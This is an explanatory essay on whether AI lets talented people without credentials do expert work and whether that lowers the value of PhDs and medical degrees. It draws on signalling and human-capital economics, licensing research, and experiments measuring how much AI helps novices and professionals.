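# Does AI lower barriers for talented, self-directed people and reduce the value of PhDs and medical degrees?

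## What is being claimed about AI, talent and degrees?

A credential is a formal qualification, such as a degree, that other people accept as evidence about its holder. A PhD trains people to do original research and typically takes five to seven years. Medicine takes longer, and a student who starts today will spend nearly a decade in education before practising as a full doctor. People accept the delay and cost because these degrees lead to work that usually pays well and that people without them can't do or aren't allowed to do.

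Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have put this bargain in doubt. They answer technical questions on demand and write working code, and AI systems have begun to solve old mathematical problems and produce scientific papers that pass peer review. Some technologists conclude that a capable person with enough drive no longer needs the degree. Others, such as Chu (2026) in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, expect doctorates to become more important because somebody has to be able to judge and correct AI systems.

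The case against degrees combines two claims. The first is that AI lowers barriers by letting capable people without credentials do expert work. The second is that credentials will earn their holders less. The second is presented as a result of the first, but either could be true without the other.

### A vaccine for one dog

Paul Conyngham is a Sydney technology entrepreneur with a background in data analysis but not biology. His dog, Rosie, had a skin cancer called a mast cell tumour that remained after surgery and chemotherapy, and vets expected her to live only months. Conyngham asked ChatGPT for help, and according to Fortune (2026) it suggested immunotherapy and directed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales.

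Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* gives the fullest account of what followed. Conyngham paid the centre to sequence the tumour's DNA. He then used ChatGPT to look for neoantigens, the altered proteins on a tumour that an immune system can learn to attack, and modelled them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He took his chosen targets to Pall Thordarson, who directs the university's RNA Institute. Thordarson's team made and packaged the mRNA within two months, while Conyngham worked through a long ethics application so that a vet at the University of Queensland could give the injection. A month after treatment, Rosie jumped a fence to chase a rabbit.

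This is weak medical evidence because Rosie was one animal and received another immunotherapy drug at the same time. Thordarson says it is hard to tell which treatment did more. Rosie's largest tumours shrank, but some tumours remain. Accounts also differ on how much of the analysis Conyngham did himself. Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) credits the genomics centre with both the sequencing and the mutation analysis. Thordarson says the remarkable part was the choice of neoantigens, because someone without training in biology, medicine or chemistry made it.

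In Thordarson's version, a barrier fell because Conyngham, who had no relevant credential, did work that would normally go to a specialist. But nobody else's credential lost value. Scientists sequenced the tumour and manufactured the vaccine, and a vet administered it. Conyngham's initiative brought them a project they would not otherwise have had, since Thordarson's group had never worked on a cancer vaccine before. The hardest part for Conyngham was getting permission. He said that "the red tape was actually harder than the vaccine creation", as quoted in Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026).

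Degrees would also lose value if AI systems did experts' work by themselves, even if talented outsiders gained nothing.

### The words the argument depends on

Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from text, such as the standard dose of a drug or the steps for making mRNA from a DNA template. Tacit knowledge is judgment that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who learns to tell when the tension in a tissue is wrong. The paper uses schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge and years of work as a rough measure of tacit knowledge. The PhD fits this scheme badly because it counts as schooling but consists largely of supervised practice.

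In this debate, agency means the tendency to set one's own goals and pursue them without being told to. A doctoral student shows agency by noticing an odd result in the laboratory's old data and spending three months investigating it, although no supervisor asked. Conyngham also showed agency when he persuaded sceptical university researchers to help a dog.

Assisted performance is the quality of the work a person produces while using AI, and unaided skill is what the same person can do without it. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) opens with a group of American medical residents (doctors in supervised training) who were relying on an AI tool for interpretation on a mission trip in Uganda when they lost power. From then on, they had only their unaided skill. The two can change separately as people learn. In a 2026 experiment led by the economist David Autor, described in SmarterArticles' *AI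 and the Graduate Premium* (2026), senior patent lawyers kept their gains once the AI was gone, but junior ones on average did not.

### Who argues what

Jad Tarifi makes the most sweeping case against degrees. He earned a PhD in AI from the University of Florida in 2012, spent nearly a decade at Google, where he founded its first generative-AI team, and now runs Integral AI, a startup that builds AI agents. In August 2025 he told Business Insider that nobody should do a PhD without being "obsessed with the field", and that anyone unsure should default to no. He also argued that medical school teaches outdated material and relies on memorisation, so medical and law students risk wasting years. He made exceptions for the obsessed and for people who choose a young field, such as AI for biology. Business Today's *‘Don't bother with a PhD’* (2025) has longer quotations.

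Tarifi's argument is mainly about time. A PhD takes five to seven years, and in the interview reported by Shibu (2025), in *A Ex-Google AI Pioneer Says Getting a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AI will have solved most of the field's problems by then, including its application to robotics. Because this argument is about AI overtaking graduates, it would hold even if nobody without a degree ever did expert work. He brings in talent and initiative in a separate remark to Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, where he calls higher education "on the verge of becoming obsolete" and says people will thrive by cultivating agency, unique perspectives and human bonds instead of collecting credentials.

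Al-Sibai pointed out in *Founder of Google's Generative AI Team Says Don't Even Bother* that the advice also carries lopsided risks. If students avoid medicine and AI then stalls, patients will bear the harm in a world already short of physicians.

*Agency Is Eating the World*, Gian Segato's 2025 essay for Pirate Wires, argues that AI is causing "the unraveling of credentialism", and that what will separate people is whether they act without waiting for validation, instruction or permission. Becoming an expert takes years, and even the most driven person cannot spend those years in every field at once. Segato argues that this made each specialism a small local monopoly, and a degree was a way into one. He says AI breaks the monopoly because, for many tasks, a $20 ChatGPT subscription now achieves what used to take several years of experience. At his first company, he needed nine months to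 get from an idea to a working prototype, mostly because he had to learn the basics, and he estimates that a far better product would now take one week. Segato was a founding data scientist at Replit, whose AI tool lets people who cannot program build software, so he has both a close view of the technology and a stake in the argument.

Segato exempts medicine, so his essay does not support the case against medical degrees. He expects AI to spread unevenly, depending on how much risk a society will tolerate. He predicts that energetic generalists will soon fill marketing, data science, financial modelling, architecture and counselling, where a bad result only means trying again. He treats healthcare, biological research, defence, space exploration and AI research itself differently. Where mistakes can kill, he expects regulation and continuing demand for specialists whom others can hold to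 account, much as airlines still carry human pilots.

Medvi, which has since come close to his vision, fits this exemption rather well, because AI replaced most of the usual company but not the prescribers. It sells weight-loss drugs online and had $401 million in sales in 2025 with two employees, the brothers Matthew and Elliot Gallagher, who built it with AI. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports that Matthew Gallagher uses outside firms for the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, and that the business faces a growing number of allegations.

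David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argued more narrowly in February 2024 that expertise earns a premium only when it is both necessary for a task and scarce. He compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because almost any controller could do the guard's job and not vice versa. Anything that makes expertise less scarce should therefore make it cheaper.

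Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, is wary of the idea that easy access to information lowers barriers by itself. In 2005 the investor Marc Andreessen marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore now had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge at will. Autor replies that computers had the opposite of a levelling effect. They made information easy to get, which raised the value of deciding what to do with it, and the people who decided were mostly graduates. He thinks AI could undo some of this because it can support decisions as well as supply facts, but he expects it to help people who already have "foundational training". He imagines replacing the fuse box in his own old house with the help of a YouTube video and finding that the box doesn't match the one on the screen. An amateur would then risk a shock or a fire, while an electrician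 would adjust. Likewise, an experienced medical worker might learn to use an unfamiliar catheter with AI guidance. An untrained adult might manage it too, but not if something went wrong.

His model for how expert work spreads is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only physicians could do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Lowering the barrier around physicians' work took a new credential, as well as new training programmes and a long fight with the American Medical Association over the law.

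### The argument in four premises

None of the three men sets out the case against degrees step by step. Below is a strong version, drawn mostly from Segato.

1. **Knowledge was the scarce input.** Talented outsiders could not do expert work mainly because they lacked knowledge that took years to acquire. The evidence to look for here is cases where people have the knowledge and something else still stops them, such as a lack of practice, equipment or legal permission.

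2. **AI now supplies that knowledge cheaply to anyone who asks.** Controlled experiments bear on this most directly. They give AI to people without the training and compare their work with that of trained people. Results age quickly, since a trial with a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 one. For work in which the AI may be absent or wrong, experimenters also have to test what people can do without it.

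3. **Initiative is what remains scarce.** If everybody has the knowledge, the gains go to those who act on it. Testing this means finding out whether able and self-directed people get more from the same tool than others do. Stories about founders help only a little, because founders who fail rarely make the news. Segato himself leaves a loose end here: he calls agency a psychological trait and also says that people can absorb it, and if they can, it need not stay scarce.

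4. **Credentials mainly certified the knowledge.** If so, the price of a credential should follow the price of what it certified. Economists who study degrees have other explanations of why they pay, among them that a degree proves ability and that some degrees open the way to a licence, meaning legal permission that the law denies to everyone else. Pay and hiring records from before and after the spread of AI are the natural test.

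If the first two premises are true, AI lowers barriers. The third is about who benefits. Only the fourth implies that degrees lose value, so someone could accept the other three and still advise a student to go to medical school.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues have written the step from cheap knowledge to cheaper schooling as a formal model. In it, the codified knowledge available on a job, *Z*, is what the worker learned at school, *E*, plus what the machine supplies, *M*:

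*Z* = *E* + *M*

Output in the model depends on *Z* and the worker's tacit knowledge. If one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and a better-schooled colleague has 12, the colleague's advantage is 20 percent. If an AI then supplies each of them with another 10 units, they have 20 and 22, and the advantage shrinks to 10 percent. Pay in the model follows proportional differences like this one, so a year of schooling earns a smaller premium. The better-schooled worker is no less productive and may well earn more in absolute terms. "Degrees are losing value" can therefore mean that the percentage pay gap between graduates and others is narrowing while graduates earn more, a much milder claim than Tarifi's warning about wasted years.

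The model's result depends on adding the machine's knowledge to the worker's, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. If workers need some knowledge of their own before the machine's is useful, as Autor argues with his fuse box example, simply adding the two no longer works, and schooling could keep its premium or even increase it.

A second, underlying disagreement is about which kind of knowledge AI supplies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that it supplies codified knowledge, and that judgment gained through practice stays with the worker who gained it. Autor thought in 2024 that AI was poor with facts and rules but "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", because it learns from examples, much as an apprentice does. If he is right, the second premise applies more widely than the people who usually rely on it suppose, and years of practice protect experts less than the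 surgeon's example suggests.

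## What does a degree give its holder besides knowledge?

Besides knowledge, a new doctor finishes training with years of supervised practice, an academic record that hospitals can use to judge her ability, and legal permission to treat people. During training she also worked with equipment, colleagues and patients that outsiders can't easily reach. AI could replace some of this but not all of it, so its effect on the value of a degree depends on whether employers and patients were paying mainly for knowledge or for these other benefits.

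### What students learn

Economists call a person's knowledge and skill human capital. Gary Becker, whose 1964 book *Human Capital* made the phrase standard, treated education as an investment. Students pay fees and give up several years of wages, become more productive, and later earn more as a result.

AI competes most directly with the codified part of what a degree teaches, which is why schooling earns a smaller premium in the model by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. But students also learn things that aren't written down or aren't on the syllabus. In *a follow up on college and signaling* (2015), on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith listed reading, writing, working in groups, communicating, arguing, mathematics and programming among the obvious skills that college teaches. AI now writes and programs well, but working in a group is about as hard as it was. In *Human Capital vs.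 Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (2018), Huntington-Klein adds handing work in on time, which students practise every term though professors don't list it as a learning objective. Having AI write an essay probably won't make a student more reliable.

### Practice, equipment and patients

PhD students spend years practicing research, and getting better at it, under an experienced researcher. Medical residents do the same with patients. AI can set practice cases and comment on the answers at any hour. If Autor is right that it picks up tacit knowledge from examples, it may also be able to give some of the advice that supervisors give. But it can't provide a patient who agrees to be treated by a learner while a senior doctor stands by to take over.

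That supervision costs money, and Becker argued that when a skill is useful to many employers, trainees pay for their own training by accepting low wages, because an employer who paid for it would lose the investment when the trainee left. Doctoral stipends and residents' salaries roughly fit this pattern. The arrangement also depends on trainees doing useful routine work, which AI may start to do instead.

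Training also gives people access to laboratories and colleagues. Conyngham needed a university institute to make his dog's vaccine. A doctoral student there would have had a laboratory bench and experienced colleagues to ask about odd results. AI can replace some of that advice, but not the bench. Mathematicians need little more than a computer and the literature, so I expect outsiders to break through sooner in mathematics than in cell biology, where researchers have to grow cells.

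### A degree as proof of ability

Employers usually can't see how good applicants are before hiring them. In economics, a signal is a costly action that lets others infer an ability they can't see directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a degree can work as a signal even if it teaches nothing, as long as it costs able people less than others. He counted time and unpleasantness as costs, along with money. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow's "Higher Education as a Filter" described universities as sorting people twice, when they choose whom to admit and whom to pass. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *what arrow said* (2012), credits Arrow with answering many later misreadings of the idea in advance.

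As an invented example, suppose half of all workers are strong and worth 200 to an employer, and the other half are weak and worth 100. Employers can't tell them apart in an interview. Suppose also that a degree teaches nothing, and that getting one costs a strong worker 60 and a weak worker 120.

Employers expect graduates to be strong workers, so they pay them 200 and pay everyone else 100. A strong worker spends 60 on the degree to gain 100, so strong workers take it. A weak worker would spend 120 to gain the same 100, so weak workers don't take it. Employers then find that every graduate is worth 200 and have no reason to change what they pay. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming.

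If nobody could get a degree, employers would pay everyone the average, 150. When degrees are available, a strong worker keeps 140 after paying for one, and a weak worker gets 100. Both are worse off, but neither could do better by changing their own choice alone.

Suppose AI cuts the weak worker's cost to 80, perhaps by writing essays that the worker could not, while the strong worker's cost stays at 60. At the old pay, a weak worker would gain 20 by enrolling, so some enroll. As they graduate, the average graduate becomes less valuable, and employers lower graduates' pay. Weak workers stop enrolling once the pay gap has shrunk to 80, their cost of a degree. Graduates then earn 180, and a quarter of the weak workers have degrees. In a group of 80 workers, the graduates would be all 40 strong workers and 10 of the 40 weak ones. These 50 graduates are worth 9,000 in total, or 180 each.

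Suppose instead that AI cuts the cost of the degree to 20 for strong workers and 40 for weak ones. Everyone now gets the degree, and employers pay everyone the average, 150. They still assume that anyone without a degree is weak and worth 100, so even a weak worker gains 10 by spending 40 to earn another 50. Employers no longer learn anything from the degree, but every worker is still better off getting it. Spence noticed this possibility in 1973, writing that "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

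| | Degree costs strong / weak workers | Who takes it | Graduates' pay | Strong worker keeps | Weak worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 / 120 | Strong workers | 200 | 140 | 100 |
| AI helps weak students | 60 / 80 | Strong workers and a quarter of weak workers | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| AI helps all students | 20 / 40 | Everyone | 150 | 130 | 110 |

In the last row, the degree costs a weak worker twice as much as a strong one, as it did before AI. It fails as a signal because it no longer costs weak workers more than the pay gap, which is what kept them out. The model also allows other outcomes. With costs of 60 and 120, for example, employers might pay everyone 150, and then nobody would spend 60 on a degree to earn at most another 50. So the model shows how AI could ruin a signal, but it can't predict whether that will happen.

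Nobody's knowledge or productivity changed in the example. A signal loses value when less able people can obtain it more easily, which is different from knowledge becoming easier to get. If every pharmacist can ask an AI about drug interactions at work but pharmacy students still sit their exams without one, knowledge is easier to get, but the degree may be as hard for weak students to earn as ever. Conversely, if students cheat their way through a course, the degree can become a worse signal even though employers badly need the knowledge it covers. The two changes overlap when a good AI tutor helps weak students learn enough to pass honestly, because the degree becomes a worse signal but its holders know more.

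Universities and employers can respond by asking for more. In the example where AI helps only weak students, a degree a quarter harder would cost strong workers 75 and weak workers 100. Weak workers would gain nothing from it, and strong workers would keep 125, which is better than 120 but still worse than the 140 they kept before AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much more detailed model, where companies sell AI help to applicants. When imitation gets easier, able people have to produce more to stand out, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. This can leave society worse off even when employers still identify everyone correctly. Engineering students in India already describe something similar in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), and one reports that job interviews are much harder than the job itself.

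Employers can't always ask for a slightly higher credential, because credentials come in large steps. If the next step up were a master's degree that cost strong workers another 60 and raised their pay only from 180 to 200, they wouldn't take it. Spence made the general point that signalling works only if there are enough signals in the right range of costs.

Vaccari's model also includes a type of evidence that AI can't easily produce for someone, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants who want to stand out use this evidence first, but employers have limited time to supervise people. A PhD or a residency is in part a long supervised trial, and a professor who has watched a student work for five years knows things that no transcript contains. AI should therefore weaken these credentials as signals less than it weakens degrees based on essays written at home, or the written job applications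 that Galdin and Silbert (2025) study in *Making Talk Cheap*.

### How much of the extra pay is for proof?

Economists disagree about how much of graduates' higher pay comes from the skills a degree teaches (human capital) and how much from what the degree signals to employers. Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University and wrote *The Case Against Education* (2018), gives the best-known high estimate for signalling, 80 percent, and attributes the other 20 percent to human capital. In a draft chapter on Econlib (2013), he acknowledged that very few labour economists who specialise in education would endorse anything close to that split. Fabian Lange and Robert Topel reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found little support for signalling as the explanation of graduates' higher pay.

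Caplan's main evidence is that the final year of a degree raises pay far more than the earlier years do, a pattern economists call the sheepskin effect, after the material of old diplomas. If employers paid only for learning, a student who left after three years of a four-year degree should get roughly three quarters of the gain. In the studies Caplan collected, estimates of the extra pay for finishing range from 24 to 58 percent for college and from 3 to 27 percent for high school.

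But people who drop out differ from people who finish in more than starting ability. Huntington-Klein simulated a million students who all begin equally able, so a degree can't signal starting ability. Each learns a random amount every year, and the university fails the tenth who have learned least. Pay equals what people can do. The second year of study then appears to raise pay by 28 percent, the third by 31 percent and the final year by 115 percent. A large sheepskin effect can therefore come entirely from learning, because those who leave early have learned little.

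Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025), in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, try to account for ability by following the same 1,176 white American men through their careers and using their pay histories to estimate abilities that tests miss. In a simple comparison, each extra year of schooling goes with about 8 percent more pay. They attribute 47 percent of that increase to abler men getting more schooling, 39 percent to diplomas and 14 percent to learning. Excluding the share due to ability, the split between learning and diplomas is 26 to 74, close to Caplan's. Almost all the diploma effect comes from college.

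Kejriwal and colleagues count everything people gain by finishing as signal, which Huntington-Klein's simulation gives good reason to doubt. Their method also relies on men who earned wages before they finished their education. Employers may care less about a degree when someone has a work record, so Kejriwal and colleagues think their estimate of the diploma's value could be too low.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of the diploma from the effect of what its holder knows. If the pass mark is 70, a student who scores 70 knows about as much as one who scores 69, but only the first gets the diploma. Clark and Martorell (2014) compared students just above and just below the pass mark on American high school exit exams and found little evidence that the diploma itself raised earnings. An earlier version, *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark,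 2010), combined data from Florida and Texas and ruled out an effect larger than five or six percent.

University results seem to matter more, at least early on. In *A question of degree*, Feng and Graetz (2017) compared London School of Economics students who just got a First, the top class of British degree, with those who just missed it. Those who got a First earned three percent higher wages and were 14 percentage points more likely to work in a high-wage industry. In the United States, Khoo and Ost (2018), in *The effect of graduating with honors on earnings*, found that graduating with honours raised pay for two years, but the gain had disappeared by the third.

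Graetz (2017), in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning*, shows that these studies can't separate signalling from human capital. Employers who see only the diploma don't know who scored 69 and who scored 70. They pay for the average difference between everyone who passed and everyone who failed, which may come from talent or from what students learned for the exam. Graetz had claimed the opposite in a working paper with Feng before he noticed the error. The studies do measure how much employers rely on the diploma when they can't see a person's ability.

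Researchers can also look at what happens to pay after hiring. If employers soon find out how good workers are, a misleading signal can't raise pay for long, yet the pay gap between more and less educated workers lasts or grows. Lange used this reasoning in 2007 to calculate that signalling accounts for at most 45 percent of the return to education, and his preferred figure was 10 percent. Caplan objects that the signal can get graduates good first jobs, where they learn valuable things. By the time employers find out how able these graduates are, they really are more productive than equally able people who never got such jobs.

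Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used a cleverer comparison from Norway, where reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling reached municipalities at different times. Employers who know that a law kept someone in school pay only for what the person learned in the extra year, because the year is no evidence of ability. Employers who don't know about the law also pay for the ability they wrongly infer. The difference in pay is the value of the extra year as a signal of ability. Each extra year raised pay by 7.9 percent, of which 70 percent came from higher productivity and 30 percent from signalling. I find this the most persuasive of the estimates, but it concerns Norwegian teenagers who had to stay in school, and they are very different from people who choose to spend six years on a doctorate.

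The split is hard to measure partly because the same fact often fits both explanations. Huntington-Klein discusses a leading economics and business programme in Colombia that cut its required courses, after which its graduates earned noticeably less early in their careers. The courses may have taught something useful. But top local employers also set applicants written exams that covered the dropped material, so graduates may have lost pay because they did worse in the exams, whether or not they would have needed the material at work.

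"Ability" also covers anything that makes a person worth employing, including persistence and tact, and no researcher can measure all of it. If schooling leaves test scores unchanged, a believer in human capital can argue that it improved something else. Even with perfect data, there would be no single right way to divide the credit between learning and signalling, as Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013). If people need to learn to read in order to send the signal, then taking away the reading also takes away the return to signalling. Huntington-Klein concludes that the evidence rules out pure signalling and pure human capital but doesn't show how much each contributes.

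Whichever share is right, the more strongly somebody believes, with Caplan, that employers pay for proof rather than knowledge, the less they should expect easy access to knowledge to hurt graduates. A chatbot that can answer any pharmacology question doesn't reduce the value of a signal that never depended on pharmacology. Graduates should worry instead about anything that lets weak students pass. So far AI has raised university grades only modestly where it has raised them at all, according to *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026). But students who see college mainly as a signal have more reason to let AI do their coursework, as *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out, and each student who does so weakens the signal a little for the others.

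### Permission

Employers can choose to hire someone without a degree, but they can't ignore a licensing requirement. If AI made the weak workers in the earlier example as productive as the strong ones, everybody would be worth 200 and a degree would be worthless as a signal. But if the law reserved the job for degree-holders, they could still charge more than outsiders earned elsewhere, as long as customers wanted more of the service than the licensed workers could supply.

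AI can still lower licensed workers' pay without any change in the law. If one doctor with AI can see three times as many patients, and patients don't want three times as many appointments, hospitals need fewer doctors. But unlicensed outsiders, the competition Segato has in mind, can't do licensed work until legislators or regulators allow it.

The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger reported in 2013 that 29 percent of American workers needed a government licence for their jobs, and that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Government certification, which vouches for someone's competence but doesn't stop others from doing the work, was associated with a much smaller increase in pay. This suggests that licensed workers earn more mainly because the law keeps others out. The 18 percent figure may overstate the effect of licensing, because licensed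 people may also be more capable in ways that a survey can't measure.

Defenders of licensing say it protects the public from bad work, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2016 study of American states with different rules for nurse practitioners, Kleiner and three colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, but they found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan found in 2008 that when states made new teachers pass tests, teachers' pay rose but their educational backgrounds did not improve. However, Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers in American states and cities in the early twentieth century.

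These results are compatible because nurse practitioners are already trained clinicians, so restricting them does little to protect patients, while many midwives in 1900 had no formal training at all. Whether AI weakens the case for medical licences depends on which of these groups an outsider using AI resembles. Even if the case for change were strong, licences would still be required until the law changed.

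A medical degree is a required step towards a licence, although in most countries graduates must also pass further exams or complete supervised work. Outside a few fields, such as clinical psychology in the United States, a PhD does not lead to a licence. Anyone may prove a theorem, publish a paper or run a company's research team if others will read the paper or fund the team. The premium for a PhD therefore depends on what its holder can do, what the degree shows about them, and the laboratories and colleagues it gives them access to. AI can compete with each of these without a change in the law.

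## How close can people without the training get to expert work when they use AI?

Even where no licence is required, outsiders have to do the work well enough for somebody to want it. Ideally, a study of how close AI brings them to expert work would compare outsiders without AI, outsiders with AI, trained people, and AI alone on the same task. Testing AI alone matters because an outsider's good result may be the AI's work rather than their own.

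### Consultants and marketers

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on data-science work that the firm would normally give to a specialist. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. A randomly chosen group used ChatGPT with GPT-4, its latest model at the time, after 20 minutes of training. The others got 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. The firm's own data scientists did the tasks without AI to provide a benchmark.

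Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, measured against the data scientists' average. As a group, they still fell short of the data scientists. Those who could already code a little matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but scored well below them on prediction. When everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the other consultants.

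The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 could explain well but couldn't solve by itself, so a person had to contribute at several points. That makes this a fair test of a human and an AI working together, but the sizes of the gains are specific to GPT-4. A 2026 model would probably do more of each task alone. The comparison also makes the consultants look a little better than they should, because a data scientist competing with them today would be using AI too.

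Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested AI with both specialists and outsiders in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. The participants were 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology company, according to *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*. The specialists were web analysts who regularly write the company's online articles. Some of the outsiders were marketing staff, who do related work but don't write articles. The rest were software developers and data scientists, whose jobs have nothing to do with writing for customers. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

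With AI, marketing staff, developers and data scientists all planned articles about as well as web analysts did. The marketing staff also wrote them about as well, but the developers and data scientists didn't, although they had the same tools.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) uses interviews from after the experiment to explain why technical staff often made the AI's draft worse by editing it. They edited it as if it were documentation, removing the salesmanship, cutting articles below the length that does well in search engines, and deleting the lines that ask readers to do something. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The staff might have done better to leave the draft alone.

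If the 78 employees were split evenly by occupation and by whether they used AI, each of the six groups had about 13 people. A trial that small could easily miss a modest gap between marketing staff and web analysts, so "about as well" is imprecise. The failure of the technical staff is the firmer result, because a difference has to be large to show up with so few people.

A much bigger trial at Procter & Gamble fits the finding about planning. According to The Decoder's *AI users can match two-person team performance, study suggests*, 776 professionals spent a day developing product ideas, and AI removed the difference in performance between technical and commercial staff. The Decoder also reports that people working alone with GPT-4 or GPT-4o did 37 percent better than people working alone without AI. But nobody had to make the product. An outsider who can now write a convincing plan has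 made real progress, but may still be unable to carry it out.

### The same models at a screen and in a laboratory

Two biology studies, both using models from about mid-2025, separate knowing from doing more clearly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on difficult computer-based questions. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, switching between tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they had only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

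Experts had answered four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On one set of virology questions, which biologists wrote to be hard, novices with almost no background scored 5.1 percent with only the internet and 27.7 percent with AI, while trained biologists scored 22.2 percent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and ten novices is a small sample for a general claim.

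Novices using AI would often have scored higher if they had relied on it more. On a molecular biology test, the novices with AI scored 25.3 percent, the experts 32.5 percent, and AI working alone 49.2 percent. The AI working alone received a single plain prompt per question, while the novices had as long as they needed, could compare several models, and mostly tried to verify the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI did better.

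On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8 percent on the questions they attempted, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. However, a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so this is weak evidence that the novices added anything of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports higher scores for newer models, with GPT-6 Astra at 57 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65 percent, both using tools.

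In a physical laboratory, AI helped far less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions or teacher. Half, chosen at random, had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

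Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI was useless. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

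Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. It is easier to recognise a dish of healthy cells after seeing one than after reading a description. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones no more often, because as novices they had little basis for spotting a bad recommendation.

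Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the novice still has to do the lab work by hand. The trial also provided a laboratory, which Conyngham had to go to a university to get. Work with people has a similar limit. A lawyer has to find out what a client hasn't thought to mention, and a chatbot has only what somebody types into it.

### When AI works alone

The consultants used GPT-4, and AI has improved greatly since then. Much of the evidence on the newest models comes from testing them without a human partner, against the standard a professional has to meet. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, design and data analysis, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same client.

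When the index came out, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. AI working alone still fails on about five in six projects of this kind, but it succeeds about six times as often as before. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

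Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In November, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

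AI does better on work with a clear brief. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5 percent on its test of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

When AI alone is good enough, as with those charts, anyone with the same subscription gets the same result, so customers benefit but no individual outsider gains an advantage. Bojinov, who helped run the IG experiment, told Charter that in a field people don't understand, "we are just performing at the baseline of the model".

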